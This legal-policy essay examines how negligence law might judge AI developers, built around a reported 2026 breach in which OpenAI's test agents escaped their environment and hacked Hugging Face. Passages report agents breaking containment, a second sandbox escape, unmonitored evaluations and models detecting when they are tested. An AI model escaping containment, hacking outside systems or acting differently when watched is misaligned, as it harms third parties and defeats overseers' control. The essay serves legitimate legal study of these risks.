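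A company that followed a sensible ordinary internal policy has a stronger case before a jury, and one that departed from its own safety practice and increased the risk has given the plaintiff evidence. Plaintiffs have had less success arguing that adopting a policy creates a new duty. In 2017, a federal court in Kansas rejected one such theory in a suit by farmers and others over genetically modified corn, where the only losses were financial. Hugging Face would face the same difficulty if it argued that OpenAI's safety commitments created a duty to protect it.

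### How experts would fill the gap

No official document describes a careful hacking test for a frontier model, so standards would probably reach the jury mainly through expert witnesses. An expert can cite a published standard to show that their view of careful practice is more than personal opinion. But the standard has to apply to the defendant, and courts have excluded experts who judged a manufacturer by workplace rules written for employers. AI cases will involve many such arguments, since a rule for a hospital that uses a model may be a poor guide to what the model's developer should have done.

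Courts may allow expert testimony even when no safety standard directly applies. In *Jaycox v. Terex* (2021), a federal court in Missouri let an expert rely on "equivalent" standards and left the jury to decide how much weight to give that testimony. An expert on the July breach could draw on ordinary computer security, where engineers have much more experience with separating networks, revoking stolen credentials and responding to alarms. Those precautions do not depend on who the attacker is, so they are relevant even though the agents were unusual attackers.

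The date of a standard also matters. Mississippi's supreme court held in 2002 that an engineering standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. Courts are more willing to let a later standard show that a safer design was possible at the time. This distinction would come up often with frontier AI, which changes every few months. A plaintiff could use a rule from August 2026 to argue that a precaution was feasible in June, but would need other evidence that a careful developer would have thought of it then.

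### Does negligence need a settled standard?

Courts were deciding negligence cases long before there were standards bodies. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the English case that introduced the reasonable person test. A farmer's neighbors warned him repeatedly that his haystack might catch fire. He disagreed, and the haystack caught fire and burned down their buildings. The jury had no industry standard for haystacks and only had to decide whether a sensible farmer would have listened to the neighbors.

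A settled standard is also less useful when a technology is new. Hurwitz and Lu point out that standards usually come after accidents, once engineers have learned what goes wrong. With AI, governments and companies are writing standards before they have much experience of accidents. Custom deserves respect because it reflects what an industry has learned, and a two-year-old custom reflects very little. If a developer shows the jury a certificate, the plaintiff can reasonably ask which accidents the certifiers learned from when they decided what to check. The developer can ask the same question about any standard the plaintiff prefers.

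The strongest objection is that even if every jury defined reasonable care correctly, developers would have had to guess the answer in advance. Fathom, an advocacy group working on AI governance, complains that courts define reasonable care only after somebody has been hurt, and that the people who define it are not experts. It sympathizes with a juror who must decide whether an AI company chose the right tests and safeguards ten years earlier. Fathom argues that the field will have changed so much by the time of a verdict that the verdict probably won't tell companies what to do next.

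This is a real drawback of negligence, and strict liability avoids it. But the objection applies mainly to questions that quickly become outdated, such as which test for dangerous abilities was the best available in 2026. It applies much less to whether a developer should pause a dangerous experiment when an alarm goes off and nobody understands why. Fathom doesn't conclude that developers should be strictly liable, either. It wants experts to write the standards and keep updating them, which would keep negligence and give the jury standards to apply.

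The other worry is that a company's own lenient plan will become the benchmark. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be somewhat tempted to accept a NIST framework or an ISO certificate as good enough, especially when the alternative is an open-ended question. Kierans and colleagues report research with judges, lawyers and insurers in which nuclear operators with thorough governance documents could significantly reduce their exposure to liability. Companies with thorough documents often take thorough precautions too, but a company can obtain the documents without taking the precautions.

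OpenAI's framework shows how this could happen. The April 2025 version required adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reached the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability, but it required safeguards during development only at the "Critical" threshold. If that text still applied in July 2026, OpenAI could tell a jury that it tested a "High" model with its protections off and broke none of its own rules on safeguards. The jury could find those rules too weak, as plaintiffs have argued about other industries' standards, including a gun maker's. Courts also have little reason to defer to AI engineers as they defer to doctors, because AI engineering is not a licensed profession. Still, a juror who sees one written plan and no alternative may well use it as the standard.

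A jury could also punish the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises to monitor every test and misses a few, while another promises nothing and monitors none. A plaintiff suing the first can show the jury a broken promise, while a plaintiff suing the second has to persuade the jury that monitoring was necessary. SB 53 reduces this problem by making large developers publish something on each subject, but they can still publish very little.

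### What a plaintiff could say about July 2026

Two suits over the Hugging Face breach have already raised these questions. On September 29, 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," which sounds closer to strict liability than to negligence. But according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group also alleges carelessness, claiming that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public," as Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*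 (2026) reports.

A plaintiff suing for negligence would have to say which safeguards. The support for the obvious candidates varies a lot.

| Precaution | Support in existing documents or practice | OpenAI's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the test after the June 27 alarm | Ordinary security practice; SB 53 requires a plan for serious incidents, but not this step | Staff did not yet understand what the alarm meant |
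| Run its reasoning monitors on the test | OpenAI already used them on many training runs and most internal coding agents | No statute or outside standard required it |
| Cut the test off from every server with internet access | Nuclear plants often isolate critical systems this way | The agents needed to install software, and the flaws they used were unknown |
| Keep the public product's safeguards on | OpenAI's own released models | The test was meant to measure the models' full abilities |
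| Drop unsolved tasks, or teach agents to give up safely | No document that predates the breach | Hard tasks are how a company discovers new abilities |

The best claim is probably the one about monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company ran its evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A defense lawyer would point out that OpenAI had since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the June version might have done worse. Even so, the plaintiff would not need an industry standard, because the company had built the precaution, used it elsewhere, and left it off a test meant to bring out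 dangerous behavior.

The claim about the June 27 alarm is nearly as good, partly because OpenAI published a summary saying that early signals "should have" led to a faster response, which is roughly what a plaintiff has to prove. Its technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have." OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using a later improvement like this to prove negligence, but the plaintiff may use it to show that the precaution was feasible if OpenAI denies that.

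Negligence in isolating the test environment would be harder to prove. OpenAI's first public statement called the environment "highly isolated," but Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI contractor who has audited systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that an environment connected to a software-download service was not truly sealed off. The plaintiff would have to persuade a jury that a frontier developer should meet something like a nuclear plant's standard, and *The T.J. Hooper* gives only partial help unless another AI company already met that standard. The case would be weakest on the public product's safeguards, because switching off the classifiers was a sensible way to find out how dangerous the models were, and the companies' frameworks call for them to find that out.

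No standard covers the unsolved tasks that OpenAI gave its agents. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the breach, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In hindsight, it looks unwise to have given very persistent agents many possibly impossible problems and no good way to stop. It is much harder to say whether a careful developer would have seen this in June, and neither SB 53 nor ISO/IEC 42001 would help a jury decide.

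OpenAI replied publicly that California is targeting a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The claim has some support, since Anthropic and Meta both said after the July breach that their models had hacked real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. As a defense to negligence, it is an appeal to custom, and Hand would answer that a practice can be careless even if several companies share it.

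The reply is also risky for OpenAI. If it means that even careful laboratories cannot reliably contain their models, it helps a plaintiff argue that testing them is abnormally dangerous. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents escaped a sandbox again in September, even after OpenAI had upgraded its security. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, told Booth that people should prepare for a world in which "even best practices aren't really good enough." If the plaintiff's argument succeeded, OpenAI would have to rely on the rule's limit to physical harm, which protects it in a case about stolen code and credentials but would not protect it if escaped agents shut down a hospital.

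## Judging care when experts disagree and models are opaque

The AI experts who would testify in a suit over the Hugging Face breach disagree in public about a great deal, but much of that disagreement concerns questions that a negligence jury doesn't have to answer. It therefore doesn't show that a jury couldn't choose between them.

### What the experts disagree about

Experts disagree most visibly about the size of the risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026) reports this estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but rejects it, and worries more about people using AI to hurt others. Researchers as a group are also divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading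 AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

Experts also disagree about whether particular safeguards work. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to score well on them.

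To find breach, a jury has to decide only whether this company should have taken this precaution before this accident, and it can often do so without settling the other two disputes. For the company that skipped $2 million of monitoring when a $100 million disaster was possible, monitoring was worth buying if it would have cut the chance of disaster by more than two percentage points. If the plaintiff's expert estimates four points and the company's expert estimates two and a half, the company was careless on either estimate, even though the experts disagree a lot about how well monitoring works. The company has a defense only if an expert puts the figure below two points.

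When a precaution is expensive, the jury can't avoid the argument about how likely a catastrophe was. Suppose a plaintiff argues that a company should have delayed a model for a year, at a cost of $1 billion, because the model might have caused $10 trillion of harm. If the chance of that harm was 1 in 5,000, the expected loss was $2 billion and the delay would have been worth it. If the chance was 1 in a million, the expected loss was $10 million and the delay would have been a waste. No expert can give the jury a well-tested estimate of that chance.

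### Agreeing about the risk and not about the evidence

Experts can also agree with a conclusion but reject the argument for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophe. The argument rests on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent milder kinds from causing catastrophe.

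In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but the company removed nothing.

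Nobody in this exchange was deciding whether Anthropic had taken reasonable care. If someone had sued over an accident that July, the defense could have used METR's agreement as evidence that the risk looked small. The plaintiff could have used the same review as evidence that the company didn't know how well its safeguards worked. A jury could accept both arguments and would still have to decide what Anthropic should have done. The reviewers' reasoning would also be little help to Anthropic in a suit over a stronger model, because it relied on the models' limited ability.

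A second review led to a dispute that could bear more directly on breach. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a company promises extra precautions once a model passes some threshold, a jury might have to decide whether the model had passed it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* made a similar complaint about an earlier report, from February 2026, concluding that it did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

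The evidence behind such judgments can be ambiguous even to people who have seen all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of what Anthropic showed it as having "multiple plausible interpretations." Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. A court could get around such redactions, since a judge can order a company to hand over documents and bar the other side from publishing them. The jury might then see more than METR's readers did, but the evidence would be no less ambiguous.

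### How much they agree on precautions

Surveys of experts show much more agreement about safety practices than about the odds of disaster. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) sent 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 replied. The average response to each statement was agreement. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous abilities, let outsiders audit their models, restrict how people may use them, and hire people to attack the models to find weaknesses.

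A year later, for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. The experts' specialties ranged from critical infrastructure to biological weapons. Three measures did best, each with more than 60% agreement in all four areas of risk surveyed: sharing reports of safety incidents, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release.

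A plaintiff could use these results against a developer that did no testing at all. They would help much less against a developer that tested badly, because agreeing that companies should test for dangerous abilities doesn't settle which tests to run, for how long, or on what kind of network. Experts who all endorse audits might split evenly on whether OpenAI should have stopped its test on June 27. The first survey also had a small sample of people who already worked on AI safety or governance, and both surveys predate the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

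### How judges screen experts

Federal judges screen experts under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side that calls the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The drafters added the "more likely than not" wording in December 2023 because some judges had been admitting weak testimony and leaving juries to evaluate it.

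The leading case on expert testimony is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The families of two boys born with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Published studies of patients had found no link, but the families' experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and a new analysis of the published data. The Supreme Court told trial judges to screen expert testimony by considering whether the expert's method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, whether any standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. A judge may rely on some of these factors and ignore others. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this screening duty to testimony from engineers and other technical experts.

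Some testimony about AI would do well under this test. An expert who says that a monitor would have caught the agents in July can run the monitor on the saved logs, count the alerts and report how often it raises false alarms. An expert who says that a different training method would have produced a less aggressive model has a harder time, because there may be no such model to test. Testimony that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction would probably fail, but a plaintiff suing over a stolen database wouldn't need it.

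State courts have their own rules on expert testimony. In California, where the public interest group sued OpenAI, state judges follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). They must exclude speculative testimony and leave genuine scientific controversies to the jury.

### The jury's choice, and who loses when it can't choose

Once the judge lets both experts testify, the jury may believe either, or parts of each. Lawyers help jurors decide by cross-examining the experts about who paid them, what they ignored and whether they have said something different before. Jurors who can't follow the engineering can still learn a good deal from an expert's refusal to answer a simple question, but a confident expert can also fool them.

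Medical malpractice law has a "two schools of thought" rule for cases where experts disagree. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a surgeon used a tourniquet while operating on a man's leg, and the man later suffered nerve damage. Experts disagreed about whether a careful surgeon would have used one. Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a doctor is not liable for choosing a treatment that a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals support. The doctor must prove to the jury that this support exists. The rule keeps jurors from deciding which side of an unresolved medical debate is right.

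The medical rule would favor frontier developers. So few companies train frontier models that their own engineers make up much of the relevant profession, and a bad practice shared by two or three laboratories might count as a school of thought. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, by contrast, courts can find an entire industry's custom negligent. Some scholars would still bring courts closer to the medical rule. Ramakrishnan lists Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma among those who propose a professional standard of care for AI developers, modeled on medical malpractice.

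If the science stays unsettled, the plaintiff in a negligence suit usually loses, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. The families in *Daubert* lost before trial because the lower courts, on remand, excluded their experts. Rule 702 applies equally to both sides but hurts plaintiffs more, since a plaintiff with no admissible expert may have no case, while a developer with none can still argue that the plaintiff has not proved the claim.

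The most serious form of the complaint about courts and experts is that the less anyone knows about whether a safeguard works, the easier it is for a company that skipped it to escape liability. Strict liability would fix this by removing the need to prove breach, though the victim would still have to prove causation. Moving the burden of proof on breach to the developer would also fix it, and courts already have some experience with such rules.

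### Does anyone need to open the model?

Unlike ordinary software, a modern AI model does not follow rules written by programmers. Engineers can read all of its weights and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Many people think this opacity rules out negligence, because a jury cannot find the mistake.

Abraham and Rabin (2019) made an early version of the argument in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*. They expected suits over self-driving cars to fail because courts could not resolve the specialized engineering disputes involved. They wanted manufacturers to finance a fund that would compensate people injured by highly automated cars without requiring proof of fault or a defect.

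Bryan Casey (2019) defended fault-based liability for robots in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, a play on res ipsa loquitur, the rule Gladys Escola relied on. Casey and Ramakrishnan are both open to letting juries infer carelessness from what a machine did. The broader reply to the opacity objection is that negligence concerns the decisions people made about the machine. A jury can ask what the company tested, what it learned, who objected, and why it released the model when it did. For example, one suit over a teenager's suicide alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a day before Google. If that is true, jurors can judge the decision without understanding the model's internal workings.

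Courts already do something similar with people, whose minds they cannot inspect either. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), which Ramakrishnan discusses in connection with the duty of care, New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for supervising an employee negligently. The claim depended on whether the bank knew, or should have known, from the employee's past behavior that he was likely to commit fraud, not on why he did it. A developer that sees agents breaking out onto the internet in May is in a comparable position in June, because it too has past behavior to go on.

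Courts can also use accident rates in place of an explanation. With self-driving cars, a jury can compare one company's crashes per million miles with another's. This is harder with general-purpose models, because people use them to write essays, diagnose rashes and attack computer networks, and no unit like the mile covers all of these uses. Courts would have to compare rates one use at a time, and there may be no rate to compare for rare disasters.

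Abraham has since moved some way toward the reply. In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts can get around many "black box" obstacles with ordinary legal tests, including in cases about self-driving cars. Whether a company's conduct was reasonable and whether a product's design was defective are objective questions that don't depend on a machine's state of mind. They think a harder problem is that no single rule suits every use of AI. They would apply negligence to some uses and products liability, strict liability or new legislation to others. Their argument gives little support to the claim that courts cannot judge care in AI at all, but it leaves room for strict liability where care is especially hard to judge.

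Opacity still hurts plaintiffs when they have to show that a precaution would have helped. If a plaintiff argues that another month of testing would have revealed a dangerous tendency, the developer can answer that the model might have shown no sign of it, because some models can detect when they are being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own assessment and warns that such awareness may be more common than it believes. If nobody can say what the extra month would have found, the plaintiff loses on that point. The objection is much weaker for precautions outside the model, such as cutting off its network access, because those work the same way regardless of what happens inside the model.

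### Inferring carelessness from what the model did

A plaintiff may also have trouble finding an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the big AI companies founded and largely staff many of the leading independent testing groups, and that many of them probably still hold shares in those companies. The groups also need the companies' permission to examine their models. METR, for example, has several staff members who have worked at frontier developers, and it needed Anthropic's cooperation to review the company's internal report. Academics, too, have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

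Res ipsa loquitur, the rule under which Escola won her verdict, offers a way around this. Ramakrishnan thinks its requirement of exclusive control is little help with AI, because control doesn't separate accidents that suggest carelessness from those that don't. The *Restatement (Third)* instead requires only that the accident be of a type that ordinarily results from the negligence of people in the defendant's position. That test fits AI better, but judges would still have to guess which kinds of model behavior qualify.

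Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule, which would work roughly like this:

1. The plaintiff shows what the model did, perhaps from saved conversations, and that it caused the injury.
2. The judge decides whether a jury could call that behavior a malfunction.
3. If so, the plaintiff has met the burden of production, which means offering enough evidence to get to the jury. No expert on breach is necessary.
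4. The developer puts on its own evidence that it was careful.
5. The jury may infer carelessness from the malfunction, but it doesn't have to.

A stronger version would also shift the burden of persuasion. The developer would then have to prove that it more likely than not took reasonable care, and the plaintiff would win if the evidence were evenly balanced. Unsettled science would therefore count against the developer instead of the plaintiff, but a careful company could still escape liability.

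Ramakrishnan offers three ways to define a malfunction: behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, behavior that violates society's clear expectations of safety, or behavior that goes against the developer's own specific intentions. The article develops only the first two in detail. Ramakrishnan also suggests that courts could start without a definition, as they did with "defect" in the early days of products liability. That precedent is not very reassuring, because Calabresi and Hirschoff found that courts struggled for a long time to settle what a defect was.

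A chatbot that urges a distressed teenager to kill himself is the clearest case. It violates any sensible expectation of safety, and a person who did the same might well be committing a crime. Ramakrishnan argues that such behavior is strong evidence of negligence, because the developer either skipped a precaution that would have detected the danger or knew of it and released the model anyway. The family would need the conversations and proof that they caused the death, but would not need an engineer to explain what went wrong in training.

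Small changes in the facts can change whether the malfunction rule applies. Ramakrishnan imagines a lawyer who truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability, discusses hypothetical cases about suicide with it, asks for details such as the height of nearby bridges, and then kills himself. The chatbot's answers helped cause the death, but it did only what a reasonable research assistant would have done, so the malfunction rule would not apply. Strict liability for every such death would push developers to make their models refuse ordinary questions.

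Medical advice is harder to judge. A chatbot that invents plainly false information may be malfunctioning, but a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong is not a malfunction, even if the patient dies, because careful doctors make such mistakes too. The patient's family would have to prove negligence in the usual way, for example by showing that the developer released the model knowing that it missed heart attacks in women. They might also need a doctor to testify that the diagnosis was not plausible, but independent doctors are much easier to find than independent experts on frontier models.

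The suicide case supports an inference of carelessness but the wrong diagnosis doesn't, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose careless developers' chatbots handle a tenth of all chatbot conversations. They urge suicide in 1 in 100,000 conversations with distressed users, while careful developers' chatbots do so in 1 in 10 million. About 92% of the victims would then have been using a careless developer's chatbot. Now suppose careless developers' chatbots get 8% of diagnoses wrong and careful developers' chatbots get 5% wrong. Only about 15% of the misdiagnosed patients would have been using a careless developer's chatbot, so a jury could infer very little from the error alone.

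The inference is also weaker than it looks against a very large company. With 100 million of these conversations, a careful developer in the example would still expect about ten incidents, and a careless one about 1,000, so a jury that hears about a single death can't tell whether the developer was careful. But the developer can count its incidents and the victim's family can't, which is a good reason to let the family reach the jury and leave it to the company to show its record.

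The July breach would probably count as a malfunction under the first definition, since a person who broke into Hugging Face's servers would have committed a crime. A plaintiff would then not have to prove what a careful hacking test looks like. The limited duty to prevent purely financial losses would still be an obstacle for Hugging Face.

One objection to the malfunction rule is that it could reduce what the public learns. A plaintiff who must prove fault has to search a company's records, and such searches have exposed dangerous products in other industries. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. Plaintiffs would often investigate anyway, because evidence of outrageous conduct can win punitive damages. The suits over chatbots and suicide already include detailed allegations about rushed safety testing.

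In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) warns about how courts might define "malfunction." The *Restatement (Third)*'s rules on products treat a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. That works for an airbag, which the maker designs to open under certain physical conditions. If it opens as designed and a passenger is hurt anyway, it hasn't malfunctioned. But AI developers tend to state their safety goals as outcomes, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content." Every crash or harmful answer would then count as a malfunction, and under strict products liability the developer would pay for each one, however careful it had been. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalizes companies for adding safety measures that cannot work every time.

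Geistfeld criticizes the definition of malfunction in products liability, but his objection also applies to Ramakrishnan's third definition, which depends on the developer's own intentions. If a company tried to block all help with computer worms, its model would malfunction whenever one clever user got through, while a company that never tried would have no such intention for its model to violate. Ramakrishnan partly addresses this by including intentions that a developer was negligent not to have, but applying that clause would reopen the debate about reasonable care that the rule was meant to avoid. The first two definitions are less vulnerable to the objection because society doesn't expect a filter to catch everything.

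The tax would also be lower under negligence. Proof of a malfunction would only get the plaintiff to the jury, and the developer could still win by showing that its filter was good. But it would have to pay for a trial or a settlement, and the stronger version of the rule would make it prove its care with the same disputed evidence that now defeats plaintiffs. Under that version, a careful developer whose safeguards nobody knows how to evaluate would lose cases it deserved to win.

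## Hindsight bias in judges and juries

A careful developer can also lose because jurors judge its care only after an accident, and people who know that something happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012) see a clear danger for lawsuits, because the law of many nations lets courts judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted.

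### Bias, bad luck and ordinary learning

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* (Rachlinski, 2000) describes his experiment, in which undergraduates read a short account of the events leading to a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace treaty. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different ending had occurred, and told a fifth group nothing about the outcome. He then asked the students what probability they would have given each ending without knowing the result. They rated an ending as more probable if they believed it had occurred.

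Rachlinski attributes hindsight bias to people learning from an outcome without noticing. Students who heard that the British had won probably concluded that weapons and training matter more in such wars than knowing the terrain. Even if they tried to set the result aside, they still had that conclusion. Jurors in a suit over the Hugging Face breach would have the same difficulty. They would know that agents posting messages on a software server were a sign of trouble, and would find it hard to imagine an OpenAI manager who did not know this.

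Outcome bias is a separate mistake, in which people think a decision was bad because it ended badly. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes an experiment in which Baron and Hershey told people that 8% of patients die from a certain heart operation and asked them to evaluate a surgeon's decision to operate. People rated the decision higher if the patient lived, although everyone had the same 8% figure. A juror with this bias could know exactly how risky a model was and still blame the company for bad luck.

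People can reasonably infer some things from an accident. Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, notes that estimates of the danger of launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather were probably far more accurate after it exploded. An accident can also be fair evidence of carelessness, as the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur assumes. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argues that legal writers have not properly separated hindsight bias from this rational use of outcomes. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for handling such evidence in a "scattershot" way.

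How strongly an accident suggests carelessness depends on how common carelessness is, and judges often get this wrong. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) describe an experiment they ran with Chris Guthrie in 2001 on about 160 federal judges. In the scenario, a barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passerby. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time, and a carefully secured one 1% of the time. Out of 100,000 barrels, 90 carelessly secured ones and 999 carefully secured ones would fall, so the chance that carelessness caused the accident is about 8%. More than 40% of the judges put it above 75%.

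### The flood and the railroad

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias using a negligence case about a drawbridge. They had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to a half-hour recording about whether the city of Duluth should pay an operator to watch a new bridge in winter and raise it if ice or loose boats threatened to dam the river. The recording explained that the operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

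Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The rest heard nearly the same evidence as a trial, after the city had declined to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of the planners, 24% (6 of 25) favored hiring an operator, while 57% of the jurors (29 of 51) found the city liable for not hiring one. Rachlinski counts three later studies with the same result.

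Kamin and Rachlinski admit that their student jurors did not deliberate as a group and were not told that the plaintiff has the burden of proof, which may have exaggerated the effect. The planners, rather than the jurors, may also have misjudged the risk, since people may underrate a danger that has not happened yet. In that case, the jurors estimated the risk better but would still have held the city to a standard that looked unreasonable when the city made its decision. The same could be true of frontier AI, because nobody knows whether developers' estimates of the danger are too low.

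Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, studied punitive damages by showing people eligible for jury service a video about a stretch of railroad track that regulators had declared hazardous. A third of them judged, before any accident, whether the railroad should obey an order to stop using the track. The others judged, after a train had derailed, whether the railroad should pay punitive damages. The size of the loss, either $240,000 or $24 million, made no difference to their answers. According to Lempert, 37% of those judging before the accident went against the railroad, compared with 59% of those judging after it. The average estimate of the chance of a serious accident was 37% in the first group and 56% in the second.

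Lempert doubts that these figures measure hindsight bias at all, because the two groups had different information. Only the people judging beforehand heard that derailments usually do little damage, and that a long train typically had one car of detergent, the cargo that could poison the river. Only the people judging afterwards heard that a court had already found the railroad negligent. Lempert also points out that Exxon, which was facing $5 billion in punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, helped pay for an article by Hastie and Viscusi that used the study to argue for taking punitive damages away from juries. Lempert vouches for Hastie's integrity and accepts that jurors probably do have the bias, but argues that this experiment doesn't show how strong it is.

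There is little doubt that hindsight bias exists. Rachlinski counted nearly 130 experiments and reports that every published test found it. *Hindsight bias and law*, a 2016 systematic review, found it in negligence, medical malpractice, patent and criminal cases, among others. Its size is less certain. In an earlier review, which Peters cites, Rachlinski estimated that knowing the outcome raises its perceived probability by about 15%. An increase of that size would matter most in close cases.

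### Whether judges do better

Judges are also prone to hindsight bias, so courts would not avoid the problem by giving judges more of these decisions. The federal judges who worked on the barrel problem showed it in another part of the same study. In the railroad research, judges' estimates of the chance of a serious accident rose from 20% to 36% with hindsight. Their estimates were lower than the jurors' throughout, but they rose by nearly as much.

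Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan on 84 German judges. The judges read about a criminal negligence case, and only some of them learned what harm had followed. Those who knew found that harm more foreseeable and therefore found negligence more often. However, they did not find harm in general more foreseeable. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that this question was too vague, because judges who didn't know the outcome had to guess what "harm" meant. A suit over AI would involve the same ambiguity. Almost anybody could have predicted in early 2026 that an AI agent would cause some harm, but far fewer could have predicted a break-in at Hugging Face.

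### What a court can do about it

Simple warnings do not seem to reduce hindsight bias. In some of Kamin and Rachlinski's recorded trials, the judge reminded jurors that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of other ways things could have gone. The warning made no real difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of the others.

Peters is more hopeful because of a 1998 study by Stallard and Worthington. In their mock case, 29% of people found negligence when they didn't know the outcome, and 57% found it when they knew. The 57% fell to 37% when the defense lawyer complained in closing argument that the plaintiff wanted the jurors to be "Monday-morning quarterbacks." In another study that Peters describes, people from a Phoenix jury pool judged an auditor whose client had gone bankrupt. About two-thirds of the bias disappeared when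 they had to estimate the chances of better outcomes and think of a better outcome themselves.

Rachlinski thinks that the techniques that partly reduce hindsight bias are too intrusive for a courtroom, and that the few researchers who claimed to eliminate it had confused people about what happened or asked them a different question. Making jurors write out alternative endings does seem too intrusive. But a closing argument that describes those endings is hardly intrusive, since every defense lawyer gives a closing argument anyway. Oeberst and Goeckenjan explain why such an argument might succeed where a general warning fails. They think the bias comes from careful reasoning about causes, so jurors who try harder may just build a better story about why the accident had to happen, unless they work out specifically how it might not have.

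A court can also control what jurors know. Greene (2021), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, reports that mock jurors considered the severity of the plaintiff's injuries when deciding whether the defendant was liable, although severity should affect only the damages. Judges can address this by holding a separate trial on liability first. In one set of mock trials, defendants won more often when the jury decided liability before hearing about the injuries, although the plaintiffs who won received more money. But even jurors who hear nothing about the injuries can infer from the trial that something went wrong.

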